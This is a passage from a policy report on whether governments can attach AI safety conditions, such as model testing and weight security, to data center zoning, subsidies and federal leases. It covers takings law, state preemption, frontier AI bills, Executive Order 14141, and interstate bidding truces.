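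The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) extended the tests to conditions that legislators write. The county had charged George Sheetz a $23,420 traffic fee for permission to put a small prefabricated house on his land. It took the amount from a fixed schedule instead of estimating the traffic the house would cause. The opinion's example of an unlawful condition is a planning commission refusing a building permit unless the owner hosts its holiday party. The Court did not decide whether a fee on many owners must be tailored as closely as a demand on one owner. Three concurring opinions take quite different views of that question, according to Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Revisits, Tightens Regulatory Takings Limits on Land Use Regulation* (2024).

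Most community conditions pass these tests easily. In *Something Wired This Way Comes*, Zwick (2026) argues that planners should treat data centers as heavy industry and borrow the rules that towns in the Appalachian gas fields developed for fracking. The harms Zwick lists, which include noise, heavy water use and damage to roads during construction, occur near the site, so a county can show both the connection and the size of the impact.

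Suppose a county agrees to rezone farmland for a data center only if an outside laboratory tests whether each large model trained there could help someone build a weapon, and the county sees the results.

The county would argue that *Nollan* and *Dolan* don't apply, because it isn't asking for land or money. *Sheetz* distinguishes demands for property from ordinary limits on how owners use their land. Such limits are lawful if they are reasonably necessary for a substantial public purpose and leave the owner enough of the property's value. Protecting people from weapons is a substantial purpose. The county could also have refused the rezoning, and a government that may refuse a permit for a legitimate purpose may attach conditions that serve the same purpose.

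The company would argue that the county has no power over AI models. Zoning laws let counties deal with the effects of land use, and a dangerous model threatens the county's residents just as much if the company trains it in another state. This would weaken the county's case under *Nollan* and *Dolan*, because the building itself adds almost nothing to residents' risk. The company could also argue that the county is demanding property, because test results may contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets.

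The company has the better case in most states, mainly because of the limits on the county's power. The constitutional question is more evenly balanced. Nearly all of the benefit of a safety condition goes to people outside the county, so the condition is hard to defend in court and unattractive to the county.

A county has a stronger case for imposing conditions on site security. Local police and firefighters would respond to a break-in or sabotage, so the county could plausibly require guards, access controls and an emergency plan. These measures would offer some protection for model weights stored in the building, though not against theft over a network.

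Companies can also volunteer conditions. In Virginia, the landowner formally offers the conditions on a rezoning, which are called proffers. A developer could offer to share its test results, but the county might have trouble enforcing that offer because, under Virginia law, a proffer should have a reasonable relation to the rezoning.

### Why a subsidy contract gives more room

The *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests exist to stop governments from using their monopoly over permits to get property without paying for it. They fit subsidies poorly because a company that refuses a subsidy condition can still build and pay its taxes, unlike one that refuses a permit condition.

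When a government buys, sells or builds something, it can choose its partners and terms much as a private company would. Courts call this acting as a market participant. It helps a government defend its conditions against claims that federal law overrides them or that they interfere with commerce between states. The Supreme Court set limits on this freedom in cases about construction, purchasing and timber.

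| Case | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Boston Harbor* (1993) | A Massachusetts authority cleaning up the harbor hired only contractors that accepted a union agreement for the project | Allowed, because a private owner of a construction project might do the same |
| *Gould* (1986) | Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years | Not allowed, because the state was punishing conduct that federal law already dealt with |
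| *South-Central Timber* (1984) | Alaska sold state timber on condition that buyers process it in Alaska | Four justices said a state can't use a sale to control what buyers do afterward in a market where it doesn't trade |

A safety condition most resembles the one in *Boston Harbor* if it covers only the project the government is paying for. A state could ban training large untested models in a building it subsidizes. If it instead required the company to test its models wherever it trains them, a court would probably find the condition closer to Wisconsin's boycott. Leasing land is also legally safer than selling it, because the city remains the landlord and keeps an interest in what its tenant does.

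*Boston Harbor* is an imperfect precedent. Few private landlords would ask a tenant to test AI models for dangerous abilities, so a court could conclude that the government was regulating AI through a contract. Conditions on tax breaks are also less legally secure than conditions on cash or land. In *New Energy Co. of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988), the Court held that Ohio was not acting as a market participant when it gave a tax credit for ethanol fuel. But Ohio lost because its credit discriminated against ethanol from other states. A testing condition that treated all companies alike would not have that problem.

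A state legislature that writes a testing requirement into its sales tax exemption has a stronger legal basis than a county that writes one into a rezoning. Counties can negotiate similar terms in property tax abatements only if state law allows them.

Bidding by neighboring states reduces what a state can require in exchange for a tax exemption, but probably doesn't eliminate it. If testing cost $50 million, that would be less than 3 percent of the $1.9 billion first-year saving at a site as expensive as Stargate Abilene, and a company that preferred the site would have little reason to leave over it. A state that ends its exemption, as Maine has, avoids the bidding but loses its best legal means of attaching a condition to a site.

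The federal government has the most freedom to impose conditions when it acts as a landowner. Executive Order 14141 relied on this when it tied model evaluations to federal land. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains that Congress has full power over that land and can decide whether state and local rules apply there. The institute wants data centers on federal land to be publicly owned, run on renewable energy and report monthly. It would also bar research there that supports weapons, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. The proposal therefore limits what people may use the AI for but does not include model testing.

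Federal courts have not stopped the subsidies themselves. In *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), taxpayers in Toledo, Ohio, argued that about $280 million in tax breaks for a Jeep plant distorted commerce between states. An appeals court agreed with them about the state's investment tax credit, but the Supreme Court dismissed the challenge because state taxpayers generally can't sue in federal court over how their state spends or forgoes money. It did not decide whether the credit was lawful. A competing company might be able to sue, but many companies collect similar subsidies and have little reason to challenge them.

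### States that overrule their localities

Many counties are losing even their ordinary powers over data centers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that West Virginia now prohibits counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way." Other states have set deadlines for local permit decisions or narrowed the grounds on which a locality may reject a data center. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) found in April that more legislatures were considering bills to override or authorize local moratoria.

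States have taken siting decisions away from local governments before, for other unpopular projects. E&E News' *Capital control* reports that Michigan passed a law to take control of siting wind and solar farms after a growing number of townships had effectively banned them, and that nearly 80 townships have challenged how the state applies it.

*Planning Under Preemption* (Kollar, 2026), an article in the Journal of the American Planning Association, examines preemption as it applies to data centers. A Data & Society brief on Pennsylvania (2026), which cites Kollar, urges the state to preserve municipal control. *State Intervention in Local Zoning* (de Boer, 2026) proposes a compromise modeled on housing law, in which the state sets procedures and objective standards and localities apply them. A county under such a system could enforce a noise limit but would have little room to negotiate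 unusual terms with one company.

These laws blur the distinction between a government that lacks power and one that gives way to competition. The Regulatory Review describes local bans as obstacles for states trying to attract developers, so in some places counties lack power because their state is bidding for data centers. West Virginia's legislature also cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The power counties lose is mostly control over community conditions, since few ever had the power to require tests of AI models.

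Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) could affect safety conditions because it requires governments that restrict the lawful private use of computing to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable "frontier" models, bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so that one set of rules applies statewide.

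### Rules that follow the developer

California's SB 53 is a market-access rule. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has since passed SB 315. All three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

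The EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Like the EU's law, the RAISE Act applies regardless of where a developer's servers are. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a company that trains in Texas and has customers in New York must comply. In the auction model, a rule like this costs the developer the same at W and R, so neither place loses the project by supporting the rule.

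A state can offer data center subsidies and regulate frontier AI developers at the same time. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law and has a tax incentive program for data centers, though its governor has paused the program. Site deals may also lack safety conditions because a legislature that wants safer AI gets more from a rule for every developer that does business in the state than from a condition for the few that build there.

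Other pressures have kept market-access rules modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirror what companies already do became law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before training a large model. Opponents said it would drive AI companies out of California. States compete for these companies' offices and researchers as well as for data centers.

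Developers can also keep their products out of a market. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company that does this loses customers, so the threat is less credible against a large market than a small one. A county that hosts a data center usually has too few customers for a rule on products sold there to matter.

Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* predicts that companies will challenge state laws aimed at data centers under the Commerce Clause, equal protection and federal energy law. Developers could also argue that a market-access rule regulates conduct in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A First Amendment challenge may be more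 likely to succeed, since many of these rules force companies to publish or report information.

### The federal push against state AI laws

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, but the president also told advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws.

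The order's exemption for "AI compute and data center infrastructure" applies only to the draft law, and even there it allows general permitting reforms that would override state rules. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exemption. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the missing exemption an "easy inclusion," according to The Regulatory Review.

The gap matters more for safety conditions, because rules on noise or water are unlikely to count as AI laws. A state that required model testing at subsidized data centers could say it was regulating infrastructure. The administration could answer that the state was regulating models through the data center, which is the more natural reading. Either way, the state would risk a lawsuit or a loss of grants, which it would not risk by requiring a sound barrier.

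In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, and members of both parties have since proposed federal rules for frontier developers. The table's sources are *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) for June; *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) for July; *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) for September; and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) for November.

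| 2026 | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Bars new state and local duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| September | Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws |
| November | SAFE AI Act, a House outline | Sets a federal minimum that states may exceed |

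The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, which the Secretary could renew. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

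The suspension power would solve a problem that chains of leases create for host governments. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026), a suspension order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them in the suspended work. At Abilene, that could include Oracle or Crusoe if either knowingly helped OpenAI continue the work. The developer couldn't escape the order by moving the work to another state.

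The bill would also take power from local governments that host data centers. Its ban on new duties covers "any State or political subdivision," which includes counties, so a county could not require audits as a condition of rezoning. It is less clear whether a state could impose such a condition in a subsidy contract. The state would cite *Boston Harbor* and argue that the company had agreed to the terms in return for money. The company would cite *Gould* and argue that the state was using its money to regulate. The bill preserves state procurement rules, so a state could still require tests of AI that it buys, but this exception would not cover subsidies because they are not purchases.

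Supporters of strong federal rules disagree about how much state power to give up for them. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, asking for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The AI developer Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stricter rules later.

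Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that this could produce a federal standard but expects state laws to keep varying. Until Congress acts, a state legislature that renews a data center exemption can add a safety condition to it, though the state risks a federal lawsuit or lost grants.

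## AI safety conditions tied to data center sites

So far, only the federal government has written AI safety terms into an offer of land for data centers. President Biden made the offer in January 2025, and President Trump withdrew it six months later, before any company had leased a site under it. The most ambitious proposal since then is a bill in Congress that would halt construction nationwide until the law requires federal approval for AI products.

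### The terms of Executive Order 14141

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), the Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three federal sites for a "frontier AI data center," one that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the sites, lease the land and own what they built. Section 4(h) listed ten lease terms, four of which dealt with AI models and their security:

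- Clause (iv) required companies to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards had to protect everything at the site, including model weights. The AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would choose the standards with advice from defense, energy and intelligence officials.
- Clause (v) required the data center's owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The two would cooperate on evaluating models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, to look for risks to national security and other serious risks.
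- Clause (vi) required companies to report who was financing the site and the models running there. They also had to limit the role of any investor whom the Defense or Energy Secretary considered a security risk.
- Clause (vii) required companies to join in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security. They also had to offer the government access to the models on terms at least as good as the market's.

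Clause (v) came closest to a testing requirement, but it set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a company from training or releasing one. The order called for penalties when companies broke the rules for protecting hardware on military sites, but it named none for companies that cooperated poorly with evaluators. The two departments could also drop any term they thought conflicted with national defense or the public interest.

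The clause also applied to the data center's owner or operator, which might not be the company that developed the models. A landlord could have signed the memorandum without having the right to give evaluators access to its tenant's models.

Companies would have received no subsidy in return. Clause (iii) required them to pay fair market value for the land, plus the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual demolition. The order instead offered faster development. The departments had to favor sites near high-voltage lines, and they aimed to finish permitting by the end of 2025 so that the data centers could run at full capacity by the end of 2027. This speed could have been worth more than a tax break to a developer waiting years for power.

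We don't know whether companies would have accepted the safety terms, and a refusal would have been hard to attribute to them because other terms probably cost much more. Each company had to buy enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour, and had to use American-made chips where practicable or work toward qualifying them for use.

### The revocation and the reasons for it

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14318* (2025) on July 23, 2025. It revoked the Biden order in a single sentence without giving a reason. The White House explained the decision in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), objecting to "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements." It added that complex regulations delay projects and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of other countries.

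Neither document mentions the safety clauses. The administration may have disliked them, or it may have wanted to remove the order containing them for other reasons.

There is no sign that bidding between states or counties played any part in the change. No state could offer the same land, and the only rivals the White House mentioned were foreign. A new president with different priorities is enough to explain it. Competition might have mattered later, since a company that disliked the federal terms could have built on private land in Texas, but the Biden plan never got far enough for companies to make that choice.

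Some government testing continued without the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the institute kept working with developers after the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Clause (v) would therefore have made the most difference for developers that had not signed such agreements.

The new order also changed who would pay by directing the Commerce Department to arrange support such as loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centers and the equipment they need. A government is in a better position to set conditions when it provides money than when it charges full price, but this order attached no AI safety terms to the support.

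### The federal leases offered since

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 federal sites that might suit AI data centers, and in July it picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* describes similar terms at all four. The company leasing the land takes it as it is, builds and runs the project, arranges its own grid connection and pays for the project's removal. Idaho offered an operating lease of at least ten years and no federal funding, with rent mainly in cash, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025).

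The Oak Ridge offer is the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025). The table compares its general lease requirements with the Biden order.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge lease requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Federal standards that cover model weights | The department's security rules for building on the site; model weights not mentioned |
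| Model evaluations | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and its models | Disclose foreign connections and update them within 15 business days |
| Recurring reviews | National-security assessments of the models | Reviews of foreign influence on the companies |
| Electricity | New clean power to match use every hour | New generation of any kind, on site or through a partner |

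The investor clause survived and became more detailed. The Department of Energy can end a lease if it finds a foreign influence risk that the company can't reduce enough, and the company can't appeal. It may also require advance notice when a company in the project changes its directors or borrows from a lender based in a "foreign country of concern." So the administration was willing to burden companies for national security, but it was concerned with who owned the data center rather than what the AI could do.

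The department could add safety terms without a new law. Its lease requirements forbid subleases without written approval and limit the land to uses the lease permits. Under those rules, a landlord could refuse any tenant that would not let evaluators test its models, which would solve the problem clause (v) left open.

The Department of Energy had the power and the expertise to ask about AI safety in its Oak Ridge request, but chose not to. Since 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. An appendix to the request lists nineteen kinds of harm that a project might cause, including noise, light, wildfire and radiation, but none of them comes from the AI.

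Building data centers on federal land also weakens the conditions communities can set, because local zoning does not apply there. According to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), officials are using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition.

The Energy Department announced one data center project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March 2026 and another at Paducah, Kentucky, in July, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy will supply its power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) reports more than $100 billion in private investment. The project is committed to generating more power than the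 campus needs, a community condition meant to hold down electricity bills, but the department announced no AI safety terms.

Paducah would probably have failed the Biden order's electricity requirement, because NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and the order counted gas as clean only if the plant captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. The safety terms would have cost far less. If testing cost $50 million, for example, that would be 0.05 percent of the investment. But clause (v) would have bound Brookfield, which does not develop AI models.

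Other sites have attracted less interest or moved more slowly:

- In July 2026 the department chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, according to ABC News. NNSA made any Savannah River agreement subject to safety and security evaluations, which probably concern the former weapons site and not the AI.
- At Oak Ridge the department decided not to accept the proposals it had asked for and shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.
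- The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases. Companies had to pay $250,000 on top of the land's value and show that they had recently built three AI data centers of at least 100 megawatts, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). Nobody submitted a proposal for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee (Miller, *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*).

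The federal government can also lose data center projects to other landowners, as it did at Arnold Air Force Base. Federal law requires the Air Force to charge at least fair market value, Breaking Defense reported, so it can't attract companies with cheap land. It can still make a site more attractive by putting fewer conditions in the lease. Paducah already had transmission lines, so companies would probably have accepted a safety condition there that they would have refused at Arnold.

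### The moratorium bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 that uses construction as leverage over Congress itself. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws on three subjects and expressly ended the moratorium:

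1. The federal government must review and approve AI products before companies release them, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
2. Workers must share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
3. Any data center built afterward must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. It must create union jobs and receive no government subsidy, and the communities it affects must be able to approve or reject it.

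The moratorium would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts whose racks can each draw at least 20 kilowatts or whose cooling systems pipe liquid to the hardware. Officials could use this second test to identify an AI data center from its electrical and cooling plans, without knowing what will run there. Racks of AI chips draw far more than 20 kilowatts, so AI training sites would meet this test.

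Under the bill, no single site's permit would depend on testing. The federal government would evaluate the AI and leave decisions about the buildings to communities, which suits the expertise of each. But federal review would be required only before a product's release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it inside the company without approval.

The subsidy ban would stop states from bidding for data centers with tax breaks, and the community veto would stop them from forcing a data center on an unwilling town, as West Virginia's law now allows. Some towns would still agree to host data centers, and companies would look for those towns.

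To keep data centers from moving abroad, the bill would ban American companies from selling computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws on AI approval, workers and data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The ban would start as soon as the bill became law. Nearly every country would fail the standard at first, including allies that already regulate AI, because it covers so many subjects.

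The AI Data Center Moratorium Act has little chance of passing soon. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If the current Congress ends in January without passing it, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more sympathetic, but Trump could veto the bill, and his administration is opening federal land to speed data center construction. Members who mainly want model testing can also support bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits without stopping construction.

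Other objections concern the bill's design. It ties AI safety to labor, climate and tax policy, so a Congress that agreed on testing but not on union jobs would have to amend the moratorium to end it. Developers could also keep training in their existing data centers, at least until their servers wore out. The bill doesn't define "upgrading," so it is unclear whether replacing old chips with faster ones would count. If it did, the moratorium would tighten as existing equipment aged.

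The export ban would not stop Chinese companies from using chips that China designs and makes, and it would give other countries a reason to develop their own suppliers. A supporter could answer that American chips are still the best available, so the ban would slow everyone else for some years, and that this delay is the bill's purpose. The disagreement is largely about whether other countries would use that time to write similar laws or to catch up.

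### State and local proposals

No state or locality appears to have made a building permit, tax break or power connection depend on the safety of the AI at the site. A few of the many state data center bills of 2026 may contain such a clause, but none has become prominent.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer than any other state bill to regulating the companies that run the computers. Besides its rules for developers, it covered anyone operating a very large computing cluster. When a customer rented enough computing power to train one of the models covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

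- record who the customer was and what the customer wanted the computers for;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records of the customer's access; and
- be able to shut down the customer's training or use of models promptly.

These duties would have applied to the landlord and the cloud company in a chain of leases, which are the companies a host government deals with. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He did not object specifically to the duties for cluster operators, but when California passed SB 53 a year later, legislators left them out and kept duties for developers.

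The veto is the clearest case in which competition between places may have kept a state from adopting a safety rule tied to computers. But California was competing mainly for AI companies' offices and researchers, and the governor gave a different main reason for the veto.

SB 53 also set up a group, if the legislature funds it, to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and ethical AI. As the owner, the state could set the terms of use without negotiating with a developer that might leave. But a cluster for universities and small companies would not affect how the largest developers train their models.

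States impose some security conditions on land. In 2025 Texas, which competes hard for data centers, barred many buyers tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from acquiring real estate in the state. The law drives away few projects because most AI developers are American. A cheap testing requirement would probably drive away few projects too, so the lack of one is more likely due to what legislators worry about than to a fear of losing projects.

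### How the CHIPS Act attached conditions to a subsidy

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States, and attached security conditions to this subsidy, which companies wanted badly. A company that takes the money must agree not to significantly expand its advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern for ten years. It must also agree not to knowingly engage in joint research or licensing of sensitive technology with certain foreign entities. The department can recover the whole award if the company breaks either promise.

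TSMC and Samsung accepted awards although both had factories in China, so the condition had a real cost for them. Three features made it harder to avoid than a condition set by a county:

1. One agency paid the grants, so a company could not get the same money from another state on easier terms.
2. The condition applied to the company's conduct everywhere, so moving work to a different factory did not escape it.
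3. Congress wrote it into a statute, which a new president can't revoke with an executive order.

The third feature contrasts most sharply with Executive Order 14141. Terms that exist only in a contract are less secure. For example, when the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025, it agreed to drop the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid the company.

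States still bid for factories even though there was one national funder. The CHIPS Act required applicants to show that a state or local government had offered them an incentive. New York offered Micron up to $5.5 billion, and Ohio offered Intel about $2 billion. The states competed over where the factories went, but they could not weaken the federal condition.

Congress could treat data centers the same way. If it limited the federal tax deduction for servers to companies whose large models had passed independent tests, no state could undercut the rule. Companies could still avoid it, mainly by giving up the deduction or building abroad, where governments offer their own subsidies.

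### Why regulate AI through its data centers

In 2024, Girish Sastry and coauthors set out the best-known case for regulating AI through computing power, or compute. Training an advanced model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but compute is physical, so a government can detect it, measure it and deny someone access to it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which also makes compute easier to control. Sastry and coauthors thought governments could use compute to see who was developing AI, steer resources toward beneficial uses and enforce rules.

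Most of the argument for governing AI through compute concerns chips, but much of it also applies to buildings. A gigawatt site covers hundreds of acres and needs its own substations. Its construction is visible in satellite images, which Epoch AI uses along with permit records to track such sites. A government can therefore learn that a large site exists, and roughly how much power it can use, without the developer's cooperation.

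In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government the location and capacity of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Neither decision was related to states' bidding for data centers.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and coauthors argued that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between governments and developers. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From these data and the traffic between chips, it may be able to tell a large training run from ordinary use without reading the customer's files. The operator duties in SB 1047 are based on the idea of cloud companies as intermediaries.

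Sastry and coauthors also described the limits of governing AI through compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a threshold that covers dangerous models today may miss them later. Monitoring can expose private business information, and a government that controls compute could use it to favor allies or punish critics. Any government could face these problems, but local officials would have fewer resources to guard against them.

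### Three ways around a site rule

A chain of leases between the host government and the developer is the easiest obstacle to overcome. A government can make the owner financially responsible for what happens on the site. It can also put duties on the operator or require approval for each tenant, if it does so before the companies sign their leases.

Developers can also split a training run between sites. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to one near Atlanta so that a single run could use both. If Wisconsin required testing for any run that performed more than 10²⁶ calculations in the state, a developer could do 60 percent of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations there and the rest in Georgia, and Wisconsin would count only 0.9 × 10²⁶. The state could prevent this by counting the whole run whenever any part of it happened in Wisconsin.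 The developer could then move the Wisconsin share elsewhere, but only if it had another large site with spare capacity and fast connections.

The hardest problem for these conditions is that model weights can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely copy finished models to many data centers to serve their users. If a host government discovered a dangerous model and ordered the site to shut down, copies might still run elsewhere. To be useful, a testing rule for a site would have to apply during training or before the weights left the building.

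Copying a model's weights to another site undermines a security condition less than a testing condition. Every site that stores a copy needs protection, and much of that protection is specific to the site, including guards, staff checks, control of network connections and locked-down hardware. The security condition in Executive Order 14141's clause (iv) was therefore better suited to a lease than the testing condition in clause (v). Model testing fits better in a law that applies to the developer regardless of site, such as SB 53, with site operators reporting large training runs so that regulators can check what the developer tells them.

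Security can also be expensive. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, described five levels of protection for model weights. The lowest would stop amateurs, while the highest would withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable governments. Reaching the highest level would take years of new work on hardware and facilities. A host government could probably require one of the lower levels without losing a project. If it alone required the highest, the delay could cost a developer more than a sales tax exemption is worth, and a neighboring state that required less would have an advantage.

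## Agreements to stop bidding, and competition between countries

A state that sets an expensive condition loses projects only to places that ask for less, so states could protect one another by all setting the same condition or by agreeing to stop offering subsidies. The closest American precedent is a truce between Kansas and Missouri, which held for about five years and never covered data centers.

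### The truce between Kansas and Missouri

The state line runs through the Kansas City metropolitan area, so a company could collect a subsidy for moving a few miles and keep the same workers. *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination* (Kim, 2023) reports that from 2009 to 2019, Kansas spent $199 million to bring in 7,449 jobs from the Missouri side, while Missouri spent $212 million to bring 6,565 jobs the other way. The two states spent $411 million in total, and Kansas had a net gain of 884 jobs.

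Kansas and Missouri twice failed to agree to stop bidding against each other for companies. In 2014 Missouri passed a law offering to stop if Kansas did the same. Kansas officials worried that some companies would leave the region, and they objected that Missouri cities gave bigger property tax breaks. Kansas made its own offer in 2016, but Missouri legislators rejected it because it exempted companies that put at least $10 million into a new building. Kim thinks politics explains the delay better than economics does. Governor Sam Brownback had cut Kansas's income taxes and pointed to businesses arriving from Missouri as proof that the cuts worked. Laura Kelly, who became governor in 2019, wanted to undo those policies.

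Missouri's law came first, in June 2019, and would take effect only if Kansas reciprocated, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Parson Signs Bill to End the Missouri-Kansas Border War* (2019). Kelly issued an executive order on August 2, and the two governors signed an agreement on August 13, as Knezevic (2019) recounts. The text published by the KC Chamber (2019) has these main terms:

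- It covered companies moving across the state line within seven counties.
- Each state could subsidize only net new jobs. A company that moved 1,000 jobs and added 200 could get state money for the 200.
- The governors agreed to share information about job numbers, as far as the law allowed.
- Either state could withdraw in writing if it decided that the other was not complying.
- The agreement expired when Missouri's law did.

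Good Jobs First's *First-Ever Ban on "Interstate Job Fraud"* called this the first legally binding agreement of its kind between two states. But it sets no penalty for violations and names no outside judge, so a state that thought the other was breaking the agreement could only start bidding again.

Cities and counties could still offer property tax abatements, according to CSG Midwest's *Kansas and Missouri end border war over state tax incentives* (2019). Kelly therefore asked Missouri's cities to match Kansas's ten-year limit on local abatements. Kansas City, Missouri, agreed more than five months after the truce, according to KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, Won't Tempt Kansas Companies Across The State Line*. In the meantime, it had approved a large package for Waddell & Reed, a financial company based in Kansas, to move to the city, on top of $62 million from the state. Officials said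 the truce did not apply because the deal was already under way. The company dropped the move after a merger.

Most development officials in the region told The Beacon that the truce worked for its first five years. They were judging their own conduct, but they could point to a change in it. For example, the head of Wyandotte County's development council said companies now had to raise the idea of a move themselves and were offered only the standard terms.

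### The Chiefs and the end of the truce

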